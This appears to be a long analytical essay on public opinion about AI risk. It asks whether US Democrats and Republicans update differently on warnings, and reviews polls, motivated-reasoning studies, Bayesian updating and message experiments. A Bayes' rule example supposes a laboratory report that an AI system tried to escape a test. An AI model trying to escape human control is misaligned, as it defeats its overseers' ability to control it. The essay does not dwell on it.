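In 2023, trusting the AI companies was a reason to oppose a slowdown, because the companies opposed one. Altman was telling Americans that it was better to cheer for OpenAI's success than for that of authoritarian governments. By September 2026 he was asking for a slower pace. If people judge the messenger, someone who trusted him throughout should have opposed a slowdown in 2023 and supported one in 2026.

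Trust and party loyalty predict opposite responses to the executives' appeals among Republicans. Republicans have more confidence in AI companies than Democrats do, so if people judge the messenger, the appeals should have moved them more. If people instead follow their party, the appeals should have moved Republicans less, because Trump resisted a slowdown.

Party loyalty at first appears to be the better explanation. In Politico's poll of September 13–15, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 58% and 28%. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll, adds that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States must not fall behind on AI, even if that meant taking risks.

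But these figures don't show how much people's opinions changed, which is what the predictions are about. Many Democrats probably wanted a pause because they distrust the companies, regardless of what the companies were asking for. A fair comparison would require asking Republicans the same question shortly before and after the executives spoke, which no pollster appears to have done.

Some Republicans also didn't know what following Trump on AI would involve. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Asked what Trump cared about most in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety, and the rest didn't know. Their own priority was safety for 73% and innovation for 18%, and the uncertainty about Trump's priority meant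 that those who wanted caution could believe he did too.

Those who knew otherwise could find support on their own side. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, was calling for federal action on AI. Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied the party and AI policy of a hypothetical candidate for Congress. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters reacted badly to a Republican who wanted to block state AI laws, but those in Democratic states did not. The researchers acknowledged that people are poor judges of how they will vote. Voters can also dislike a candidate's AI policy without believing that AI is dangerous.

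A Republican might also trust the executives about the danger and Trump about what to do. If that were common, the parties should differ less over the danger than over the pause. In Politico's poll, 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 11 points. The gap on the pause was 14 points, too close to 11 to support this idea.

Comparing companies is a better way to separate the effect of trust from that of party loyalty. Republicans think much better of OpenAI than Democrats do, while the two parties think about equally well of Anthropic. If trust in the speaker matters more, a warning from OpenAI's Altman should move Republicans more than Democrats, and the same warning from Anthropic's Amodei should move both about equally. If party loyalty matters more, Republicans who know Trump's position should resist both warnings.

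## The view that people update from different starting points

Two people who trust a speaker equally can still disagree after hearing her because they disagreed beforehand. Suppose one doubts that AI could escape human control and the other thinks it quite likely. A good argument for the danger might make both more worried without bringing their views any closer. If most Americans respond this way, Democrats and Republicans weigh evidence about AI similarly, and the gap between the parties comes from their earlier beliefs.

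Many psychologists have taken a gloomier view of how people treat evidence, partly because of a famous experiment with Stanford students.

### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 48 students, half firmly in favor of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. The students rated the quality of each study on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that agreed with them 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents rated the study that agreed with them −0.3 and the other −2.1.

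Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's view and find fault with evidence that does not. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people also spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs and try harder to refute them.

After the students read the same mixed evidence, their views also seemed to move further apart. Supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said 1.7 points less favorable. If people generally react like this, a balanced news report about AI would make worried readers more worried and relaxed readers more relaxed.

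Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got the same pattern, but they reject the conclusion because the students had estimated how far their own opinions had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving apart. But no replication has found this when researchers measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence.

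The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side. Both supporters and opponents moved toward the side that the evidence favored. Even in the 1979 data, supporters and opponents tended to move in the same direction after seeing only a study's result, before the details and criticisms. The study that found a deterrent effect raised support for the death penalty by 1.3 points among supporters and 0.4 among opponents, and the other study lowered it by 0.7 and 0.9 points respectively.

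Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. Biased assimilation is common, and Guess and Coppock reproduced it easily. But a person can call a study weak and still change their mind a little because of it.

### Persuasion in parallel

Alexander Coppock of Yale University ran 20 survey experiments for his dissertation (Coppock, 2016) and found that people's views moved in the direction of the information they read, whatever their initial beliefs. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues more generally that supporters of both parties update their views by roughly similar amounts.

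In a draft of his book, Coppock (2019) describes one such experiment. Some people read a newspaper article by Republican Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax, and others read nothing. The researchers ran the experiment with about 1,000 people from an online job site, and again with journalists, lawyers and others who work around policy. Among people who had not read the article, Democrats and Republicans differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the job site group and by about 2.5 points in the policy group. The article moved supporters of both parties toward the flat tax by half a point to a point.

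Most effects are smaller than that. Coppock estimates that an article or advertisement usually changes opinion by about five percentage points, and that between a third and a half of the change remains ten days later. He found some differences between groups, but no message that moved groups in opposite directions. Similarly, in the HPV vaccine experiment by Kahan and colleagues, unattributed arguments made both worldview groups see more risk, though by different amounts.

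Coppock's claim covers arguments and facts, but not signals about which group holds a view. In his example, an uncle argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner. His liberal niece may like the wall even less afterward, because she now associates it with people whose views she dislikes. But his points about security may persuade her to support other spending on the border. Voters could therefore follow party cues and still respond similarly to evidence.

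### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI system tried to escape from a test, and people think such a report is three times as likely if AI can escape human control as if it cannot. The likelihood ratio for that report is then three.

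| Invented figures | Belief before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter who trusts the laboratory | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Undecided person who trusts the laboratory | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Doubter who distrusts the laboratory | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |

The doubter and the undecided person who trust the laboratory give the report the same weight, but the doubter moves by 15 percentage points and the undecided person by 25, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. Someone who started at 90% would reach only 96%. A researcher who compares percentage points may therefore find that the report affected two groups differently even though they reasoned in the same way.

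Suppose the undecided person is a Democrat and the distrustful doubter is a Republican. After the report, the Democrat's belief rises by 25 points and the Republican's by about two, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 63. Both followed the same rule, but the Republican thought a laboratory like this one would publish alarming reports almost as often if there were no danger, and he may have had good reason to think so. An observer would probably think, wrongly, that he had dismissed the evidence to protect his party's position.

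Trust in a source affects the calculation through the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of 100 companies, when a warning drove customers away, companies that believed it were 20 times as likely to issue it as companies that did not. When the warning attracted investors, they were only about 1.3 times as likely.

Few people calculate like this. In experiments from the 1960s, participants saw a series of balls drawn from an urn and had to guess whether it held mostly blue or mostly red ones. They consistently changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. The rule is still useful here because it shows how much disagreement can arise without anyone being biased.

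### Why bias and updating look alike

Biased assimilation can also arise without any wish to protect a belief. Coppock imagines people who are sure that climate change is a hoax and that only 5% of published studies are good. They think a good study would find warming 1% of the time, and a bad study 95% of the time. Of 10,000 studies, they would expect 500 to be good, 5 of which find warming, and 9,500 to be bad, 9,025 of which find it. They would therefore give a study that finds warming about a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds no warming a 51% chance. These people are wrong about the climate, but their rating of each study follows correctly from their beliefs.

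In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), Druckman and McGrath argue that Republicans who reject climate science may be trying to be accurate but disagree with others about which evidence is credible. In their view, the evidence fits this explanation as well as the one researchers often give, that Republicans reject climate science because it contradicts what they want to believe.

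In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) trace the problem to two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they keep the information the same and vary which side endorses it. Both designs change more than the reader's motivation. A surprising conclusion gives any reader a reason to doubt the methods, and a different endorser changes how credible the information seems.

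Two of Kahan's experiments are open to this objection. People may have doubted the expertise of scientists who disagreed with them about the climate simply because they already thought those scientists were wrong. The HPV experiment shows that the messenger's apparent values matter, but it doesn't show why. Participants may have been defending their group, or they may have assumed that a professor who shared their values had considered what mattered to them.

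But starting beliefs don't explain everything. People should read a table of data the same way whether or not they like the answer, yet Stagnaro and colleagues found a bias that remained after they adjusted for prior beliefs. The true bias may be smaller, because the adjustment depends on how well a few questions captured those beliefs.

Political scientists have also argued over whether lasting disagreement is a sign of bias. Larry Bartels wrote in 2002 that people who weigh the same evidence in the same way should eventually agree, so supporters of two parties who never converge must be biased. John Bullock replied in 2009 that this holds only if the truth they are trying to learn doesn't change. The danger from AI changes as the technology does, so a lasting gap between the parties' views of it would be weak evidence of bias.

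Bayes' rule is also too flexible to test on its own. It allows any likelihood ratio for any piece of evidence, so even someone who became calmer after reading a warning could be following the rule. The view makes a testable prediction only if we also assume that nobody treats a warning as evidence of safety.

Researchers could measure the likelihood ratios instead of assuming them. In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman studied how listeners guess what a speaker means. They asked one group for its starting beliefs, another how likely the speaker's words would be under each meaning, and a third for its conclusions. Combining the first two groups' answers with Bayes' rule closely matched the third group's answers. A survey on AI could similarly ask some Republicans and Democrats how likely a laboratory would be to issue a warning if there were no danger. If those answers accounted for the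 parties' different reactions to a real warning, partisan bias would explain little of the difference.

### Where prior views of AI come from

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, such as faked election photographs, scam calls and robots caring for the elderly. The average rating was 4.45.

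General attitudes to technology had the strongest links with worry. People who strongly agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications scored about 1.3 points higher on the worry scale than those who strongly disagreed, holding other characteristics equal. People who thought that science solves problems, rather than creating new ones, worried less. Most people probably formed these attitudes long before they heard of ChatGPT. Once the researchers had accounted for such attitudes, being a Republican or a Democrat made no reliable difference to worry, although party may have influenced some of the attitudes.

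People who had used AI writing tools worried less than others and were much more in favor of developing AI. This may be because using the tools reassures people, or because people who dislike AI avoid them. Using a chatbot every day teaches someone whether it makes mistakes in her letters, but little about whether a future system could escape human control.

Religious people were slightly more worried, with a gap of about half a point between the least and most religious. Palm and colleagues also cite a study of Polish students in which the strongly religious were more fearful of AI, and a separate study in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Since Republicans are on average more religious than Democrats, religion may have contributed to their greater concern before 2025, but it can't explain why that concern then fell.

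Work is probably another influence, since employed Democrats worry more than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. But research on trade suggests that people's economic position affects their opinions less directly than expected. People who believe that open trade makes the economy more efficient and benefits consumers are less likely to want protection from imports, whatever their own economic position.

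### Who people expect to win and lose

For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 people in November 2023, about half in the United States and half in Canada. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT, then answered eight questions about what would happen if a company adopted such technology. The questions covered the company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and the effects on its workers' skills, wages, inequality and jobs. The researchers then sorted participants into four groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that identifies people with similar patterns of answers.

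| Group | Share | What its members tend to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, lowers pay and hiring, and makes products worse and more expensive |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

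Substituters were more likely to be women, middle-aged, white and rural, while Complementers were more likely to be men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban. Job exposure alone would not predict this pattern because, as Borwein and colleagues note, AI threatens well-paid office work, unlike earlier automation.

In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to labor unions, and less likely to have voted Liberal. The Substituters' belief was associated with voting for the right in the United States and the left in Canada, so general ideology does not determine it.

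These beliefs could also affect how people interpret new information. If a newspaper reports that AI can do half of an accountant's routine work, a Complementer may picture accountants with more time for difficult clients, while a Substituter may picture half of all accountants losing their jobs. The report would make the Substituter much more confident that AI will cause mass unemployment, even if neither reader cared about party. The beliefs may be hard to change with a short message. Some participants read that AI could benefit particular types of workers, and this barely affected their expectations.

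Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want to tax and regulate AI and to reduce immigration. Complementers preferred spending on education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues suggest that Republican politicians could direct their voters' fear of losing work toward immigration, as populist parties did during earlier waves of automation.

They also warn that the link with party may not last, because the Trump administration has since allied itself with the largest AI companies. Responses to Pew Research Center's question about jobs support part of this. Republicans' expectations of job losses hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, which is consistent with stable underlying beliefs. Democrats' expectations rose by 17 points, so their starting views in 2023 would have been a poor predictor of their later ones.

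### The same message for both parties

If people update from different starting points, the same message about AI should shift both parties' views in the same direction, and by similar amounts when they trust the source about equally and neither is already nearly certain. A warning that made Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried would count heavily against this view. Experiments that give both parties the same text, including the one by Battiston and colleagues, can test this prediction.

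A single message would also leave the gap about as wide as before, as in the earlier invented survey. The gap would narrow only if Republicans heard more warnings than Democrats or found them more convincing.

The yearly polls fit this view until 2023, when concern rose by similar amounts in both parties. They fit it less well afterward, when Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less. People who weigh evidence the same way can still move in opposite directions if they hear different evidence. In a 2006 experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, supporters and opponents of gun control mostly chose to read arguments from their own side. Liberals may similarly have heard more about job losses and data centers since 2024, and conservatives more about growth and competition with China.

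If so, the parties' starting points explain why they first disagreed, while how much the gap grows depends on who decides what each side hears. Party leaders and news outlets would then have a large influence on beliefs about AI, even on those of voters who judge every argument on its merits.

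## Whether the same AI risk message moves the parties differently

Since early 2024, several research teams have given random groups of people the same text about AI. Their results offer a first test of whether the parties just start from different views, in which case both should respond alike, or whether people are defending their group's position, in which case one party should resist.

### A politician without a party

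In the largest of these experiments, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians between October 10 and November 4, 2024, the day before the US presidential election. Some read nothing, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse working conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, combined both predictions and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer every question about their speech correctly before they could continue.

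Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced speech by 4, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6.

Before the speeches, participants described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. A language model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic, and the rest expressed no clear view. The speeches mostly influenced people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. After the other two speeches, participants cited job losses more often as a reason to intervene, and optimists accounted for most of the increase.

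Stanford students in the death penalty experiment said that mixed evidence had made them more certain of what they already thought, but here the speeches weakened prior beliefs. One possible explanation is that people updated by Bayes' rule, under which a pessimist learns little from a pessimistic speech. A speech also can't add job losses to the reasons of someone who would have mentioned them anyway, which explains part of the pattern.

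Responses did not differ significantly among people on the left, in the center and on the right. The researchers also asked Kahan's questions about values, which allow a rough check of his theory. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign a petition repeating its demands by 1.8 points among individualists and 1.9 among egalitarians. Both changes could be due to chance, and some people belonged to both groups, so the similarity means little.

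The subject of the speeches also made a party difference unlikely, because in 2024 majorities of both parties in the United States expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The invented politician had no party, so readers couldn't tell which side he was on. Each speech combined a prediction with a promise, so readers who wanted intervention may not have accepted the prediction. The speeches did not significantly change people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology.

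### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested claims about extinction, which are further from everyday experience. They ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would not differ in tone or political slant.

The five headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale. Ratings on it rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The correction was needed because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

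Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this.

They balanced their samples for ideology, but their article reports only combined results, not separate ones for liberals and conservatives. They have published their data, so other researchers could look for a difference. In the two experiments with only American participants, about 3,900 people saw either the extinction headlines or none. With equal numbers from each party, a sample of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in the headlines' effect on the two parties.

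Longer messages may change opinions more. In a 2021 study by Bingaman and colleagues, 55% of people who read a one-sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message. In May 2024, other researchers gave a nationally representative sample of about 3,200 Americans either a definition of AI alone or the definition followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. The article presented AI's effects on health care, jobs, public safety and education as either benefits or risks. The articles strongly influenced what people expected from AI and whether they supported its development. The studies also differed in topic, sample and date, so length may not explain the larger effect.

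### Warnings about energy use

Democrats and Republicans might well respond differently to messages about AI's harm to the environment, because Democrats care more about limiting it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages on this subject with 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some participants read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Others read that AI could reduce buildings' energy use, and a control group read nothing.

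People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The warning lowered the rating by 29 points, and the favorable message raised it by 21. The warning also raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies, but only by about 5 points on a similar scale, which could be due to chance. Judging by the reported margins of error, the warning changed beliefs by about half a standard deviation and support for regulation by about a tenth. This is another reason not to treat policy views as a measure of belief in a danger.

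The warning was about electricity, but it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 10 points. People may not fully separate different warnings about AI, even though they rate some dangers as much more likely than others.

Brodeur and colleagues also randomly attributed each message to a scientist or to a news article. The control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. But the warning lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. This is evidence against the view that people mainly judge a message by its source, but it was a weak test because the versions differed by only a few words, neither source had an obvious party or financial interest, and both gave the same figures.

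The researchers collected data on political ideology but reported no results by ideology. They had also planned to compare people with different levels of trust in scientists and the news media, but left this for future work. Even with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, their sample could reliably detect a party difference in the warning's effect only if it was at least about 20 points. If the warning had lowered Democrats' ratings by 35 points and Republicans' by 23, the study would probably have missed the difference.

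### Which warnings people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 groups of four messages, drawn from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each group. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

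This method ranks messages but does not measure whether any of them changed an opinion. Someone who found all four messages persuasive still had to call one the least compelling. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that extinction headlines raise people's estimate of what AI could do. A person may come to think a catastrophe is more possible and still be more willing to sign a petition about a chatbot his daughter uses than one about extinction.

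Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among people who had voted for Trump and among the oldest respondents. The researchers attribute this to an outlook that emphasizes security. The two groups overlap, because older Americans are more likely to have voted for Trump, and the researchers did not separate the effects of age and party. If the preference is real, a campaigner could reach more Republicans by talking about weapons than about inequality, which appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. That would show that the parties care about different harms, not that they respond differently to the same evidence.

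The researchers work for organizations involved in campaigning and policy, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. They tested only three messages on each subject, so one badly worded message could lower a subject's score. This happened with mental health, where one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average.

### An evening at Harvard

The other evidence on extinction warnings comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which polled people at a Harvard University lecture on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

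About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

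| How much people had heard about the topic | Number of people | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if people who have already heard the arguments update less. The fall among experts came from two of the ten.

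Before the lecture, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. The survey had no control group and no question about party. Although it was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Another 40 people answered only before the lecture, and if some of them left because it failed to convince them, the results exaggerate its effect. The survey shows that people who chose to attend such an event can still become more worried, but it does not show how Republicans or Democrats would respond.

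### Why "no difference by party" is weak evidence

A study can easily miss a real difference in how a message affects the two parties. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans and show a message to half of each. They can estimate the overall effect by comparing the 1,000 people who saw the message with the 1,000 who did not. To estimate the difference between the parties, they must compare two groups of 500 within each party, then subtract one party's effect from the other's. Each party's estimate has a larger margin of error because it comes from half as many people, and the difference has an even larger one because it combines both errors.

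The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are

overall effect: √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.045

difference in effect: √(1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.089.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. In this study, that means an overall effect of about 0.125 standard deviations, or a difference in effect between the parties of about 0.25. Detecting an effect or difference half as large would take four times as many people.

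| People in the study, half from each party | Smallest overall effect it can reliably detect | Smallest difference in effect it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A single message often changes opinions by about 0.25 standard deviations or less. If a message moved Democrats by 0.375 and Republicans by 0.125, its average effect would be 0.25, but it would be three times as effective among Democrats. A study of 2,000 people would still fail to detect this difference one time in five.

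Even the experiment with the invented politician was too small to reliably detect a modest difference in how the pessimistic speech affected the left and the right. The speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points on average. If a third of the participants were on the left and a third on the right, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more between the effects on the two groups. Among the Americans alone, the average effect was 6.3 points, and the effects on Democrats and Republicans would have had to differ by roughly 13 points.

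The finding does rule out a strong backlash against the pessimistic speech. If half the participants were on the left and half on the right, a 5-point drop in demand for intervention on the right would have required a rise of about 18 points on the left to produce the average increase of 6.7. Researchers would easily have noticed that 23-point difference.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a different claim, that ChatGPT is biased against the reader's own party. Among people who had not read the claim, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe it, and the researchers note that right-wing media had given much attention to "woke AI". Reading the claim made supporters of both parties more likely to believe it, and among those who read it, the gap between the parties was not statistically significant.

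The increase was larger among Democrats, but the difference had a p-value of 0.40. If the claim affected both parties equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in 40% of such studies. This does not mean that the effects were equal. The 95% confidence interval, which is much more informative than "no significant difference", can be calculated from the p-value. It runs from a difference about a third larger than the observed one in the opposite direction to a difference more than three times as large in the same direction.

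When researchers look for differences among many groups, some will appear by chance. Battiston and colleagues, for example, found that speeches on AI made opinions more polarized among people over 65 and among people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. They tested many characteristics, so these results could be due to chance. Researchers who want to learn about party should therefore say in advance that they will compare the parties, and recruit enough people to do so.

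These researchers kept signs of party out of their messages, so even a perfectly precise finding of no difference between Democrats and Republicans would not show how party leaders influence responses. The two groups could respond identically to an anonymous speech but very differently if they knew who gave it.

### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers measured opinions right after people saw the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, people who had read different speeches no longer differed significantly in whether they wanted the government to intervene or in which policies they supported. Between the two surveys, Trump won the election and the German government collapsed, so participants had heard a great deal of other political news.

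The follow-up was also too small to show that the effects had vanished. If the groups kept their original proportions, about 690 people had read the pessimistic speech and about 870 had read nothing. Comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more, slightly larger than the original effect. If a third to a half of the original effect remained, as Coppock found for other messages after ten days, it would be two or three points, and the follow-up would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

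The effects of the speeches may also have faded faster than those of other messages would, because the speeches made predictions without giving evidence. Battiston and colleagues cite research suggesting that such messages have shorter effects than factual information. However, participants had to read carefully enough to pass a test, which is more attention than most political speeches get.

Repeated warnings could open a gap between the parties even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose that each warning raises a person's worry by 5 points, half of that effect disappears every ten days, and the effects of several warnings add up. Someone who hears a warning every ten days will eventually be 10 points more worried after each one than if she had heard none. Someone who hears one a month will be less than 6 points more worried. If Democrats heard a warning every ten days and Republicans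 heard one a month, the gap between them would grow by about four points, even though both parties responded to each warning in the same way. An experiment that shows everyone one message on one day can't detect this.

### Before the parties traded places

All of these researchers collected their data before June 2026, when Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI. The table shows the gap between the parties in Pew Research Center's survey for the year of each experiment.

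| Messages | When | Party gap in concern that year (Democrats minus Republicans) | Results by party or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about extinction | February to June 2024 | −9 points | Not in the article |
| Speeches about jobs | October and November 2024 | −9 points | No significant difference by ideology |
| Texts about energy use | 2025 | +1 point | Not reported |
| Eighteen campaign messages | October 2025 | +1 point | Weapons messages did best among Trump voters |
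| Harvard lecture | March 2026 | +7 points by June | No question about party |

The responses may have changed since then. Republicans' opinion of AI companies has improved since 2024 and Democrats' has worsened, so the pessimistic speech, which attacks technology tycoons, might now persuade fewer Republicans. By the autumn of 2026, listeners could also take a warning about AI as a sign of which side of a campaign the speaker was on, even when no one named the speaker's party.

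Repeating the 2024 experiment word for word would be a good way to test whether the parties now respond differently to the same warning. If the pessimistic speech raised Democrats' demand for intervention as much as it did then but no longer moved Republicans, party politics would be a likely cause, because the words would be identical. If both parties responded about as they did before, the reversal in concern would probably have more to do with which messages each party hears than with how it judges them.

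Such a study would need about 32,000 people to detect a three-point difference in effect between the parties on a yes-or-no question like the one about intervention. Researchers could reduce the number by asking each person the same questions before and after the message, since much of the chance variation comes from existing differences between people. If the question used a scale and the before and after answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 11,500 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

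These experiments are now harder to interpret because most Americans have followed news of the calls to slow AI development, so a new warning may add little to what they know. If one party's supporters have heard such warnings more often, as Republicans had with claims that ChatGPT was biased against them, the other party's supporters could shift their views further only because the message is newer to them.

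## Whether stating that experts agree narrows the gap

The speeches and headlines in these experiments presented predictions about AI. A consensus message instead states how many experts accept a claim, without arguing for it, as in "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". Few people can judge the evidence on the climate or AI for themselves, so agreement among experts is a reasonable guide to what is true. Campaigners also hope such messages can reach people on both sides of a political dispute, since people can accept them without changing their politics.

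### From agreement to action

The theory behind this hope is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) set out in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. According to the model, a consensus message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. This estimate is the "gateway" through which the message affects everything else. A higher estimate makes people more likely to believe that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and it makes them worry more, partly because of those beliefs. Belief and worry then increase their support for action.

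The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Most saw the 97% message in some form, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group did not. Everyone answered the same questions at the start and end of the survey, on scales from 0 to 100. The first change in the table is the study's own estimate, and the others come from multiplying its estimates for each link in the model.

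| Outcome | How it depends on earlier links | Change due to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | Directly on the message | +12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 for each point of estimated agreement | +1.5 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.15 for each point of estimated agreement | +1.9 |
| Worry | 0.07 for each point of estimated agreement, plus the effects of both beliefs | +1.3 |
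| Support for action | The effects of both beliefs and of worry | +0.5 |

A message that raised estimates of agreement by almost 13 points therefore raised support for action by about half a point. Across the whole sample, worry rose by 4.5 points between the start and end of the survey and support by 1.7, so in the model the message accounts for less than a third of either rise. People may have changed their answers simply because the survey made them think about the climate. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs or their support for action. But the control group was much smaller, so the study could easily have missed small differences.

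Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) dealt with that problem in a much larger replication, *The gateway belief model*. They divided 6,301 Americans equally between the 97% message and a word puzzle. They hid the purpose of the study among questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and asked about a new Star Wars film before returning to the climate. All five outcomes rose significantly more among people who saw the message than in the control group. The comparison was again necessary, because worry rose by 0.28 on a seven-point scale among those who read the message but also by 0.18 in the control group.

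The other large test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), recruited 10,527 people, mostly university graduates, through social media. The next table compares the two studies. The replication's published effect sizes look larger partly because the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the changes in people's answers, which is narrower than the spread of the answers. The middle column divides by the spread of the answers instead, so it is easier to compare with the 27-country test.

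| Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations | Replication, as published | Replication, relative to the spread of answers | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that warming is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
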